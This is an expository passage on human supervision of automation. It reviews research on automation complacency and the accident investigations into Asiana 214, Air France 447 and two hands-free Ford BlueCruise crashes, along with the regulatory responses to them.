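A company can sometimes make up for a weakness in one part of the job by improving another. Vents that spring open when the power fails would protect all six greenhouses without extra staff or practice. A job may therefore change little after automation and still be safe. To show that an outdated job caused an accident, an investigator has to identify what the supervisor lacked and explain how it would have helped.

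### Degree of automation

Employers can also choose the degree of automation, which is how much of a task the machine performs. Researchers commonly divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree rises when the machine takes on a later stage or does more within a stage. A greenhouse system that only displays the temperature has a low degree of automation. The degree rises if the system predicts overheating, rises again if it recommends opening the vents, and rises further if it opens them itself.

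Many researchers expect a higher degree of automation to improve performance when the machine works and worsen it when the machine fails. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The main evidence for it is Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

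Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the automation by degree and by how well people performed with them, then calculated how well the two rankings matched, from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical). The average was +0.51 for performance while the automation worked. In the nine experiments that measured performance after it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, the average was −0.34. A higher degree of automation also tended to go with lower workload and poorer situation awareness, although individual experiments had conflicting results for both.

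Breakdowns seemed to harm performance most when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose or carry out actions. In those cases, the average for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This is weak support for a general rule that people should stay involved in choosing what to do, because only two of the six experiments in that comparison seem to have measured performance after a breakdown.

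Rankings also show only the direction of an effect, so a negative result could reflect a one-second delay or a complete failure to recover. In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students, who had little experience of the task and no career that depended on doing it well.

### The nuclear simulator studies

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the trade-off on licensed operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews carried out realistic procedures manually and with three increasing degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. In each scenario, the crew had to deal with a pressure relief valve that stuck open.

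The researchers found no sign that crews handled the fault worse with more automation, and no effect on workload. Situation awareness improved as the degree of automation rose, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Earlier studies had already made Jamieson and Skraaning doubtful. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) describes an experiment in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on how people handled failures. But most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone. In another study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when it ran into trouble. Experts examined 17 occasions when the operators had probably lost track of events, but the researchers concluded that performance had not declined as expected.

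They also tried to rank six realistic scenarios by how automated they were, but could justify almost any ranking depending on how they counted the automatic and manual actions. A researcher can change the degree of automation in a laboratory without changing the task, but in a real plant the two change together, which makes it hard even to derive a prediction from the lumberjack effect.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the licensed crews had faced a failed valve, while the procedure system kept working as designed. A working aid might well help people manage a fault elsewhere. They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, in which operators judged how important various plant readings were rather than recalling the readings. Eight crews might have been too few to reveal a difference, and the study did not measure routine performance, so it could test only half of the trade-off.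 The operators also reported more difficulty with higher degrees of automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), adding data from two more scenarios that again showed no effect on response time or task performance. This largely answers the objection about numbers, but not the one about the valve, which matters most for complacency. The experiment is better evidence about how crews handle a fault than about whether they notice one, because the procedure system could not go on to the next step when the valve stuck. Complacency is most dangerous when automation fails but appears to carry on normally. Each crew also met a stuck valve in several scenarios, so the later ones can't have been much of a surprise.

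Neither side has tested what happens when automation that has worked for years misleads a trained crew for the first time. The student experiments are therefore a reason to look for the trade-off in a workplace with skilled staff, but they can't show how large it will be there. A company that had people keep doing a task by hand because of these experiments would give up a fairly well-supported benefit to avoid a drawback that nobody has measured in its own setting. Jamieson and Skraaning go further in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* and question whether it helps designers at all to rank systems by level of automation.

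The nuclear results do not show that skill alone protects people, either. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency in experts as well as novices. Licensed crews differ from students in other ways, including working beside colleagues and having formal training for the plant. If those differences explain why the crews coped, the results would support careful job design, but Jamieson and Skraaning did not vary them.

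### Railway signallers at work

A field study of British railway signallers gives some idea of how experienced people supervise automation on an ordinary day. The signallers oversee Automated Route Setting, which sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which should go first when some are late. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 signallers in 24 sessions of 90 minutes, noting what each was doing every five seconds.

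On average, the signallers spent 48% of their time solely on monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on activities unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or reading a newspaper. Planning and communication took up most of the rest. They tended to sit up and watch closely around the times they intervened, and to lean back when the work was quieter. Nobody left the workstation for three minutes or more. Balfe and colleagues think that signallers may save effort by varying how closely they monitor, without losing awareness of the traffic.

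The signallers' authority probably helps. They can set a route before the system does, or disable it on one section of track and leave it running elsewhere. In most laboratory studies, people can only switch the automation on or off. A trackerball intervention typically lasted about eight seconds, so signallers got some practice and kept up with the traffic without taking over the whole job. Their information is poorer, because the system doesn't show which route it will set next and they have to predict it from experience.

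The share of time signallers spent monitoring ranged from 16% to 73%, and it differed greatly even between people at the same workstation with nearly identical traffic. Those who intervened least reported understanding the system better and trusting it more. The researchers compared groups of only five to eight people on 19 questionnaire statements for each of three activities. Chance alone would produce about three significant differences in 57 comparisons, and they found nine, so some of the link is probably real. It is less clear whether signallers who understand the system see less need to step in, or whether those who rarely step in have less reason to question their understanding.

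None of the nine differences concerned monitoring, so trust again did not predict how much people watched. The researchers also could not tell whether the signallers who watched least would have missed a failure. Most sessions ran smoothly, and everyone knew a researcher was present. To judge whether 16% was too little, a railway would need to know how often the system sets a poor route and how long a signaller has to correct it before trains are delayed.

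## Aviation: pilots as monitors of the autopilot

Air accident investigators can often connect poor monitoring to a missed failure, which the railway researchers could not do. Airliners record instrument readings, control movements and cockpit conversation, so investigators can often work out to the second what the pilots could see and how they responded.

### The work left to the pilots

The autopilot moves an airliner's control surfaces to hold a height, a heading or a rate of climb. The autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, adjusts engine power, usually to hold a chosen speed. Flight management computers store the route, calculate speeds and descents, and pass targets to the autopilot and autothrottle. Pilots who fly by hand can follow the flight director, a pair of crossbars on the main display that show which way to steer.

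Each system has several modes. The autothrottle, for example, holds a speed in one mode and leaves the power where the pilot set it in another. Abbreviations at the top of the main display show which modes are active. Mode awareness means knowing what the automation is currently controlling and what it will do next. Pilots can easily lose it because a mode can change as a side effect of something else they do, and a new abbreviation may be the only sign of the change.

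Two pilots share the remaining work. The pilot flying chooses the path and either steers the plane along it or sets the automation to follow it. The other pilot talks to air traffic control, sets the flaps and landing gear, reads checklists and checks what the pilot flying is doing. Airlines and regulators long called this person the "pilot not flying", a title that leaves out the checking.

### Asiana 214

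On July 6, 2013, in good visibility, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The pilot flying was a captain still training on the 777. The pilot monitoring him was an experienced 777 captain on his first flight as an instructor, and another pilot was observing.

The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* reports that air traffic control had asked the crew to keep up their speed until five nautical miles from the runway, and that the aircraft reached that point much too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change". But the altitude set in the autopilot was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began a climb. The pilot switched it off, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and pointed the nose down. Moving the levers put the autothrottle into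 a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controlled speed, and none of the three pilots noticed.

The table combines early figures from AeroInside's *Asiana B772 at San Francisco on Jul 6th 2013* with the timing of two cockpit calls reported by KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster.

| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 1,600 | | Pilot switches off the autopilot |
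| 73 | 1,400 | 170 | |
| 54 | 1,000 | 149 | |
| 34 | 500 | 134 | Approach should be stable by this height |
| 16 | 200 | 118 | Crew realises at about this height that the aircraft is low and slow |
| 8 | 125 | 112 | Thrust levers go forward |
| 7 | | | Someone asks for more speed |
| 3 | | 103 | Lowest speed, with the engines at about half power |
| 1.5 | | | Someone calls for the crew to abandon the landing |

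The NTSB later found that the aircraft passed 500 feet at 137 knots, the crew's target speed, and close to the correct path. The Flight Safety Foundation calls these indications deceptive, because the aircraft had been losing nearly a knot every second and was still slowing. A pilot who glanced at the speed then would have been reassured. But the engines were idling and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the path. Under Asiana's rules, the crew should have abandoned the landing for either reason.

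About 18 seconds later, the crew realised they were too slow. The instructor had thought the autothrottle was set to hold 137 knots, as MPR News (2013) reported in *NTSB: Flight attendants ejected during crash*.

His mistake was understandable. According to an account by someone who took part in the investigation, published by Informa Markets, the 777's autothrottle activates and adds power if the speed falls too low when it is completely disconnected, but not when it is connected and in HOLD. The ground instructor who had taught the captain's class didn't understand this, and the head of 777 training at a large US airline said it was not well understood there either.

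Having both flight director switches off at the same moment would also have saved the flight. In its summary of *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the NTSB notes that the autothrottle would then have returned to holding 137 knots. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of turning both switches off and then one back on, but this crew followed it only loosely and never had both off together.

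Complacency fits this accident fairly well. Watching the speed is a basic duty on any approach, and all three pilots noticed late that the display showed it falling. The NTSB attributed their poor monitoring to expectancy, workload, fatigue and "automation reliance". But they relied on the autothrottle partly because they misunderstood it, which is as much a failure of training and documentation as of attention. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said the crew "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted" (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2014).

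Asiana's policy emphasised full use of automation and did not encourage hand flying on passenger flights. The NTSB thought that with more hand-flying practice the pilot flying would most likely have noticed the speed decaying and added power. The low-speed alert was designed for cruise and did not allow for the time idling engines take to respond near the ground. The instructor had never supervised a trainee on a passenger flight with a more experienced instructor observing.

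However, the airline had already assigned two duties that could have prevented the crash. The pilot flying should have announced the mode he selected, and the crew should have abandoned the approach at 500 feet. A better-designed job would have made the crew more likely to do both.

### Where pilots look

The missed change to HOLD was typical of how pilots monitor. In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens had 20 experienced airline pilots fly a one-hour scenario with awkward events involving the automation in a full Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded what they did and tested how well they understood the automation.

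The pilots looked at basic readings such as speed and height far more than at the mode display. They often failed to confirm that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed mode changes that the automation made by itself. Sometimes they looked at the abbreviation for a new mode without working out what it meant for the aircraft. The researchers attributed these failures partly to displays that showed little about the automation and partly to gaps in the pilots' knowledge.

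Watching speed and height more than modes is sensible, because those readings show what the aircraft is doing in any mode. A pilot who misses a mode change can still notice its effects. The Asiana crew missed those too, because they had also stopped watching the speed closely. The simulator study therefore explains why they missed the mode change better than it explains why they stopped watching the speed.

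### Air France 447

Four years before the Asiana crash, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic at night, killing all 228 people aboard. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, recovered the flight recorders two years later and published its final report in July 2012.

On June 1, 2009, the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet near tropical storms. The captain had gone to rest about ten minutes earlier and left two co-pilots in charge. Ice crystals then blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot and autothrust disconnected. The fault was temporary and did not endanger the aircraft as long as the pilots kept its attitude and power roughly unchanged.

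Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but this crew never recognised that the aircraft had stalled.

| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | An alarm sounds. The pilot flying takes control and pulls the nose up |
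| 5 | The stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 | The other pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 | The left-hand speed reading becomes correct again, at 223 knots |
| 46 | The stall warning starts again and sounds continuously for 54 seconds |
| About 60 | All three speed readings agree, at 185 knots |
| 97 | The captain returns. The aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 252 | The ground proximity warning begins |
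| 263 | The recording ends |

The original fault ended about a minute after the first alarm. By then the pilots had a much worse problem, and the displays did little to help them understand it.

The flight computers' check for blocked probes worked, but the fault display, known as ECAM, listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. It also showed a maximum speed and no minimum, which could have led the crew to fear flying too fast. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The flight director's crossbars disappeared and came back, and when the stall warning resumed, they indicated a nose-up input.

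The stall warning was misleading once the stall was deep. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings of the wings' angle to the air as invalid, and the warning stopped. If a pilot then lowered the nose, the readings could become valid and the warning would start again. At least twice, the pilot flying seems to have responded by pulling the nose back up, which stopped the warning.

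### Complacency or surprise?

The BEA describes crews in cruise as doing "confident monitoring" of systems that rarely fail, while they think about the weather, the route and the fuel. This apparent complacency doesn't explain the crash. The autopilot disconnected about a second after the first disturbance in the speed readings, and a loud alarm sounded, so closer monitoring of the instruments would have gained the pilots almost no time.

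Surprise explains the first few seconds better. The BEA considered surprise a normal reaction for any crew, and thought that shock and a lack of practice at high altitude could explain the first sharp pull on the controls. The BEA could not determine why the pilot flying kept the nose up. He may have been absorbed in levelling the wings, or trying to make the climb he had wanted earlier.

Too much trust in the automation may have contributed later. The A330's computers normally prevent a stall, but that protection had been lost along with the speed readings. The pilot flying may have still believed the aircraft could not stall, and he may have followed the flight director's crossbars without checking them against anything else. The latter would be an error of commission caused by automation bias. The BEA offered both explanations only as possibilities, because the pilot could not be interviewed.

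The strongest evidence that training was lacking comes from other crews. The BEA studied earlier losses of airspeed readings in cruise and found that crews never performed the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. Almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Because those flights stayed close to their path, Air France, Airbus and the regulators took the incidents as reassurance that the existing procedure was enough, and did not notice that pilots weren't using it.

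Both co-pilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous few months, but the exercise had none of the many fault messages that the real event produced. They had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, when they expected the warning and had prepared their response. Neither had trained in flying by hand at cruising height, where the autopilot normally flew the aircraft and there is far less room for error.

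It was also unclear who in the crew was in charge. The captain had implicitly chosen the pilot flying, who had 807 hours on the aircraft type, to act in his place. The other co-pilot, who had 4,479 hours and a management post at the airline, gradually took the lead without anyone saying so. Air France did not specifically train co-pilots to run a flight together without the captain.

These are failures to adapt the pilots' job, but a technical fix might also have prevented the accident. Airbus and Air France had decided to replace this model of probe, and the airline had modified its first aircraft two days before the crash. The European regulator had reviewed the icing incidents and decided not to make the change compulsory.

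### The Paris judgment

The BEA investigates to prevent accidents, and its findings do not establish legal liability. The criminal case took much longer. Investigating judges dismissed it in 2019, but the appeal court's investigating chamber sent both companies to trial in 2021.

On April 17, 2023, the trial court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. It found four acts of negligence by Airbus and one by Air France, according to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023). For example, Airbus had not compiled different airlines' reports of speed failures, and Air France had not done enough to remind pilots of earlier incidents. But the judge, Sylvie Daunis, held that these failings had only a "probable" link to the crash, which was not enough for a conviction. Prosecutors had concluded at the trial that they could not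 establish guilt, but they appealed ten days after the verdict.

The Paris appeal court reheard the case in autumn 2025 and convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter on May 21, 2026. It fined each company €225,000, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026, summary of the judgment). The court held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes in which the pilots had acted. She did not rule out errors by the pilots, but said that "nothing can be held against them".

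In *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the Cour d'appel de Paris lists six faults. Four are Airbus's:

- It did not display a message explaining the origin of the fault within the first seconds.
- It had not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident.
- It classified the loss of airspeed as "major" when "hazardous" would have allowed the regulator to demand changes in procedures and training, and could have led to the grounding of the aircraft.
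- It delayed telling airlines what it knew, which in turn delayed decisions about training.

Air France committed two faults. It did not train crews suitably for this situation, and it did not learn enough from its pilots' reports of iced probes in 2008 and 2009 or pass the lessons on.

The court held that each fault had contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths. The 2023 judgment had accepted much of the same negligence but differed on this point.

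The judgment is weaker support than it may seem for the idea that the machine had outgrown the job, even though nearly everything on the list concerns what pilots knew, saw or had practised. Prosecutors had charged the companies with failures of information and training, so the court had to consider those failures. Also, a finding that a company's fault certainly contributed does not measure how much it contributed.

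The judgment also goes further than the BEA in places. It assigned the companies the entire responsibility, although the BEA had included the pilots' control inputs in the sequence that led to the crash. The court relied on experts who thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, but the BEA thought it was doubtless too late by the time the captain returned, when the aircraft was at about that height. If the BEA was right, a stall recovery procedure could have helped only if the two co-pilots had used it before he returned. The court and the BEA largely agree on the seriousness of the fault, though, since the BEA found that the accident did not bear out the assumptions about pilots' behaviour behind the "major" rating.

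According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal matters. That court reviews points of law and does not retry the facts. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus argues that the conviction contradicts both the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal.

### From "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring"

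US regulators had begun to redefine the second pilot's job before either crash. In 2003 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said in Advisory Circular 120-71A that it preferred the title "pilot monitoring", because it made more sense to describe pilots by what they are doing than by what they are not doing. The FAA's *ACT ARC Recommendation 16-4*, a set of proposals from an advisory committee on airline training, explains that monitoring failures kept appearing in accidents and incidents.

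Pilots did not learn how to monitor just because their title changed. The committee named Air France 447 and Asiana 214 among the clearest examples of poor monitoring, and blamed airlines' inadequate procedures and training as well as the crews. On the Air France flight, the second pilot's main monitoring failure was not watching his colleague's flying closely enough. He couldn't easily see his colleague's sidestick movements, and he was busy reading fault messages.

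A joint working group of regulators, airlines and researchers reported on flight deck automation in September 2013, two months after the Asiana crash. Its work updated a 1996 FAA study that had found weaknesses in how crews managed automation and kept track of their situation. The group found that training programmes typically did not explicitly cover how to deal with an aircraft that had left its intended path. The committee later added that pilots received limited training in handling unexpected automation behaviour.

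The committee treated monitoring as a skill with its own techniques. It recommended that pilots learn which parts of a flight leave the least time to correct an error, and move other tasks out of those periods. They should also practise switching between a chart or radio call and the flight instruments without neglecting the instruments for long, learn to recognise when the pilot flying is losing control of the flight path, and rehearse how to step in. The committee dismissed appeals to "pay more attention" as useless by themselves.

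The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), Advisory Circular 120-123, makes the path and energy of the aircraft the highest priority of every pilot on board. Both pilots must know where the aircraft is going and where it should be going, and both must be fully able to fly it by hand. The FAA considers the pilot flying to be controlling the aircraft even when the autopilot is on. It warns that policies that cover only how to operate the automation can shift responsibility onto the machine. It also tells airlines to identify suitable occasions for hand flying, which Asiana had not encouraged.

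The circular is advice, and airlines may meet the underlying training rules in other ways. It recommends that the pilot monitoring take on tasks unrelated to the flight path as far as possible, so that the pilot flying can concentrate. This creates a difficulty, because the pilot monitoring then also has to handle radio calls and paperwork. In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and his colleagues, people monitored poorly specifically when they had other tasks to do. The FAA recognises the problem and includes guidance on managing attention and distraction, but the pilot monitoring still has to divide attention between these tasks and the flight path.

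Regulators knew that monitoring was a weakness long before they explained in detail what a monitoring pilot should do. The 2022 circular came 26 years after the FAA's 1996 study. Equipment and training improved in many ways over that period, and airline flying was very safe overall, so the delay did not make automated aircraft dangerous in general.

### One pilot in the cruise

Some manufacturers also want to change cockpit staffing. Under a European proposal called extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would supervise the aircraft alone during cruise while the other rested. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that two can stay at the controls.

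A study commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded in 2025 that, with present cockpits, flights with one pilot on duty while the other rests could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as flights with two on duty. The hazards included the lone pilot falling asleep or becoming ill, the resting pilot having to act while still drowsy, and the absence of a colleague to catch mistakes.

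On Air France 447, the captain returned to the cockpit about 52 seconds after his colleagues first called him, and by then the aircraft had stalled. He had missed the events that led to the stall, and the BEA thought it very difficult for him to work out what was wrong. A pilot resting under the European proposal could face the same problem, with only one colleague to explain what had happened.

Having two pilots at the controls did not prevent that accident, and their confused cooperation contributed to it. Yet about 20 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the second pilot noticed that the aircraft was climbing and repeatedly told the pilot flying to go down. The BEA judged his instructions imprecise but sufficient for the moment. The pilot flying lowered the nose for a while, but not enough to stop the climb.

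## Driving: supervising a car that steers itself

A driver who supervises a self-steering car has no second pilot to point out a mistake. Under partial driving automation, the driver has to spot anything the car fails to handle and take over at once. Some systems require hands on the wheel, while others, including Ford's BlueCruise on approved highways, allow hands-free driving.

Steering by hand forces people to look at the road, because the car soon leaves its lane if they don't. Automation removes that pressure but leaves the driver just as little time to react. At 70 mph a car covers more than 100 feet a second, so a driver may have only a few seconds between seeing a stopped vehicle and hitting it.

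Airlines select their pilots, train them on each type of aircraft and test them regularly, but a car buyer needs only an ordinary driving licence and learns about the automation from the owner's manual, by using it, and perhaps from a demonstration at the dealership. Drivers also have no employer to design their job. The manufacturer decides what the car does, what it displays and how it checks the driver's attention, though regulators may set a minimum standard. Much therefore depends on the driver monitoring system, which uses a camera or other sensor to assess whether the driver is attentive and issues alerts.

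### San Antonio, February 2024

At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a stationary Honda in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at nearly 75 mph. The Honda's driver died. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers this crash and another in Philadelphia eight days later.

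The road was straight, dry and lit, and there was little traffic. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit in Texas. That may be why the car had stopped, but investigators could not establish the reason. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. Shortly before, another driver, in a car without cruise control, had changed lanes to avoid it.

The Ford driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. BlueCruise uses a camera to track the driver's gaze and alerts the driver after five continuous seconds of looking away. The table combines the alerts with the last five seconds of gaze data.

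| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 | Alert, after the driver has looked away for at least 5 seconds |
| About 12 | The Honda comes into clear view, 1,300 feet ahead |
| 8 | Second alert, again after at least 5 seconds |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Driver looks at the screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Driver looks at the road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Driver looks at the screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Driver looks at the road |
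| 1.2 to 0.2 | Driver looks at the screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | Driver looks at the road |

Each look at the road, even the last one of 0.2 seconds, restarted the five-second timer, so no further alert came. The software classified the driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. None of his last three looks at the screen reached two seconds, the maximum that US guidelines recommend for in-car devices. The danger was cumulative, because he spent four of the five seconds looking away.

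With hard braking and a reaction time of one and a half to two seconds, a car at that speed needs roughly 360 to 420 feet to stop. To stop in time, he had to recognise at least 3.3 to 3.8 seconds before impact that the Honda was stationary. Around that moment he looked at the road for 0.4 seconds. The alert at eight seconds had come early enough for him to stop and evidently got him to look up, but he did not keep watching the road.

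The car's other systems did not help. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for objects its sensors have never detected moving, because signs and bridges can resemble stopped cars and cause needless braking. The automatic emergency braking was on but did not detect a hazard. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to respond to a stationary vehicle when the approaching car is traveling at high speed in the dark.

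The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a crash avoidance system but does not mention the 65 mph cut-off. The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in the crash, since the driver had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. Even so, a driver could have read the whole manual without learning that the car would not slow down for this hazard.

The NTSB attributed the driver's distraction to overreliance on the automation. Its case is stronger than in most accident reports because investigators had a record of how he monitored the road as well as of the crash itself. Drivers of ordinary cars also stare at navigation screens, but one who repeatedly looked away for five seconds would probably drift out of the lane. Two weeks after the crash, he told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road", and he did meet the standard for attention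 that the car was applying in the last five seconds before the crash.

### Philadelphia, March 2024

At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stopped cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had pulled up behind it to help. The crash killed both drivers, one standing in the road and the other getting out of his car.

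In the five seconds before impact, the camera system recorded the Ford driver's eyes on the windshield and classified her as attentive with high confidence. But a photograph it stored two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark, rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel.

Investigators had another person sit in the same position in another Mach-E and look at a phone held there. The system consistently classified him as looking at the windshield. Its camera, which sits on the steering column and faces the driver, cannot see what is between the top of the wheel and the windshield, so a driver could use a phone there without receiving an alert. The NTSB never interviewed the driver or examined her phone, and its records show no call or text at the time, so phone use is likely but not certain.

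The driver was also drunk. The NTSB estimated from a hospital test that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. A later test found cannabis, which may have worsened her impairment.

She was travelling at 72 mph through a roadworks zone with a 45 mph limit. The curve of the road gave a clear view of about 524 feet. On the same assumptions as before, she needed roughly 340 to 400 feet to stop at 72 mph, but would have needed 170 to 210 feet at 45 mph. A car that swerved around the Elantra just ahead of her may have shortened her view further. The NTSB also concluded that at 45 mph the car's own warning and braking systems would have been more likely to help.

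Complacency is harder to isolate as a cause here than in San Antonio. The NTSB blamed overreliance on the automation and misuse of it, along with alcohol and speed. But the car's data show that nearly two minutes before the crash, when BlueCruise was available but not yet engaged, the driver was already doing 77 mph with her eyes off the road. She might well have crashed a car without BlueCruise that night. BlueCruise then kept a drunk and probably distracted driver in her lane at 27 mph over the limit, which may have made it easier for her to pay no attention.

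### Ford's design and the missing US standard

The NTSB credited Ford for monitoring drivers with a camera and for restricting hands-free driving to mapped highways with separate entrance and exit ramps, two safeguards the agency had earlier asked other manufacturers to adopt. But the investigators noted that drivers could still switch off automatic emergency braking while BlueCruise was steering. Drivers could also leave off the feature that adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit, or set it to as much as 20 mph over the limit. Hands-free driving remained available in roadworks with reduced speed limits.

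Stricter tests of driver monitoring already existed in Europe. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings for consumers, gives its top rating only to cars with a camera-based monitoring system that meets certain criteria. The table compares some of these criteria with the system in the two Fords.

| | Ford's 2022 system | Euro NCAP's criteria |
|---|---|---|
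| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No alert | Alert after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detection required |

These criteria would have closed the gap that the Philadelphia driver probably used. Their effect in San Antonio is less clear. The three-second limit would have brought the driver's second alert forward by two to five seconds, to about when the Honda came into view. But if he had watched the road for two seconds at any point between his two alerts, the total for short looks would have restarted and might have reached ten seconds only just before the impact, or not at all.

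The European Union has required new car models to have a distraction warning system since 2024, and extended the rule to all new cars in July 2026. China's industry ministry published a draft compulsory standard for partial driving automation in September 2025. The draft includes requirements for driver monitoring and is planned to take effect in 2027.

The United States has no equivalent. In 2020 the NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to work with SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of automation, to develop a performance standard for driver monitoring. NHTSA did research but wrote no standard, and told investigators in 2025 that SAE had shown no interest in taking part. The Transportation Department's policies on automated vehicles cover only higher levels of automation.

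The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require systems that count repeated short glances away from the road, detect whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and alert the driver sooner. It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars, to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to limit speeding. The NTSB (2026) sent the letters on April 14 and requested replies within 90 days, but it can only make recommendations.

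Ford has continued to expand hands-free driving, and in January 2026 it announced plans for a system in 2028 that would let drivers take their eyes off the road. US authorities have also opened an investigation of Comma.ai's devices, which owners attach to their existing cars to add automated steering and speed control. With such a device, one company builds the car and another is responsible for monitoring the driver.

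Regulators also lack a reliable count of crashes. Since 2021 manufacturers have had to report serious crashes in which partial automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. By the end of 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35. The NTSB thinks much of the difference comes from how companies learn about crashes. Most of Tesla's reports began with data sent by its cars. Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed, and the company learned of the San Antonio crash from the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when investigators called.

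Better automatic braking could also save lives, without relying on the driver's attention. From September 2029, a US standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, in daylight and darkness, and at least to begin braking at speeds up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that if a car going 74 mph braked as late as the standard allows at 62 mph, it would hit the stationary vehicle at about 39 mph. In one study of rear-end collisions, the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph. But the standard sets no minimum reduction in speed for cars going faster than 62 mph, so it is uncertain how much it would have helped in either Ford crash. If the Philadelphia driver had kept to the 45 mph limit, the standard would have required the car to avoid hitting the Elantra.

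### Earlier crashes with Tesla's Autopilot

The NTSB had found driver inattention linked to overreliance in each of its earlier investigations of partial automation, all of which involved Tesla's Autopilot. In the first fatal case, at Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla hit a truck crossing the highway. Autopilot used the turning force of a driver's hands on the steering wheel as a sign of attention. It was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

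In 2018 a Tesla in Mountain View, California, steered into a highway barrier while its driver was playing a game on his phone. Another Tesla hit a parked fire truck in Culver City, California, that year, and a third hit a crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019. In several of these cases, investigators inferred disengagement from the driver's failure to respond to an obvious hazard. This is weaker evidence than the gaze data from San Antonio, because the failure to respond is also what disengagement is supposed to explain.

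After Williston, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to find a better way than steering force to tell whether drivers were engaged. A sensor in the wheel can show that someone is touching it, but not where they are looking. The Fords that crashed had driver-facing cameras, which were supposed to be better than wheel sensors. Manufacturers had improved the monitoring in the eight years between Williston and the Ford crashes, but no US regulator had set a minimum standard for it.

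### A paid supervisor in Tempe

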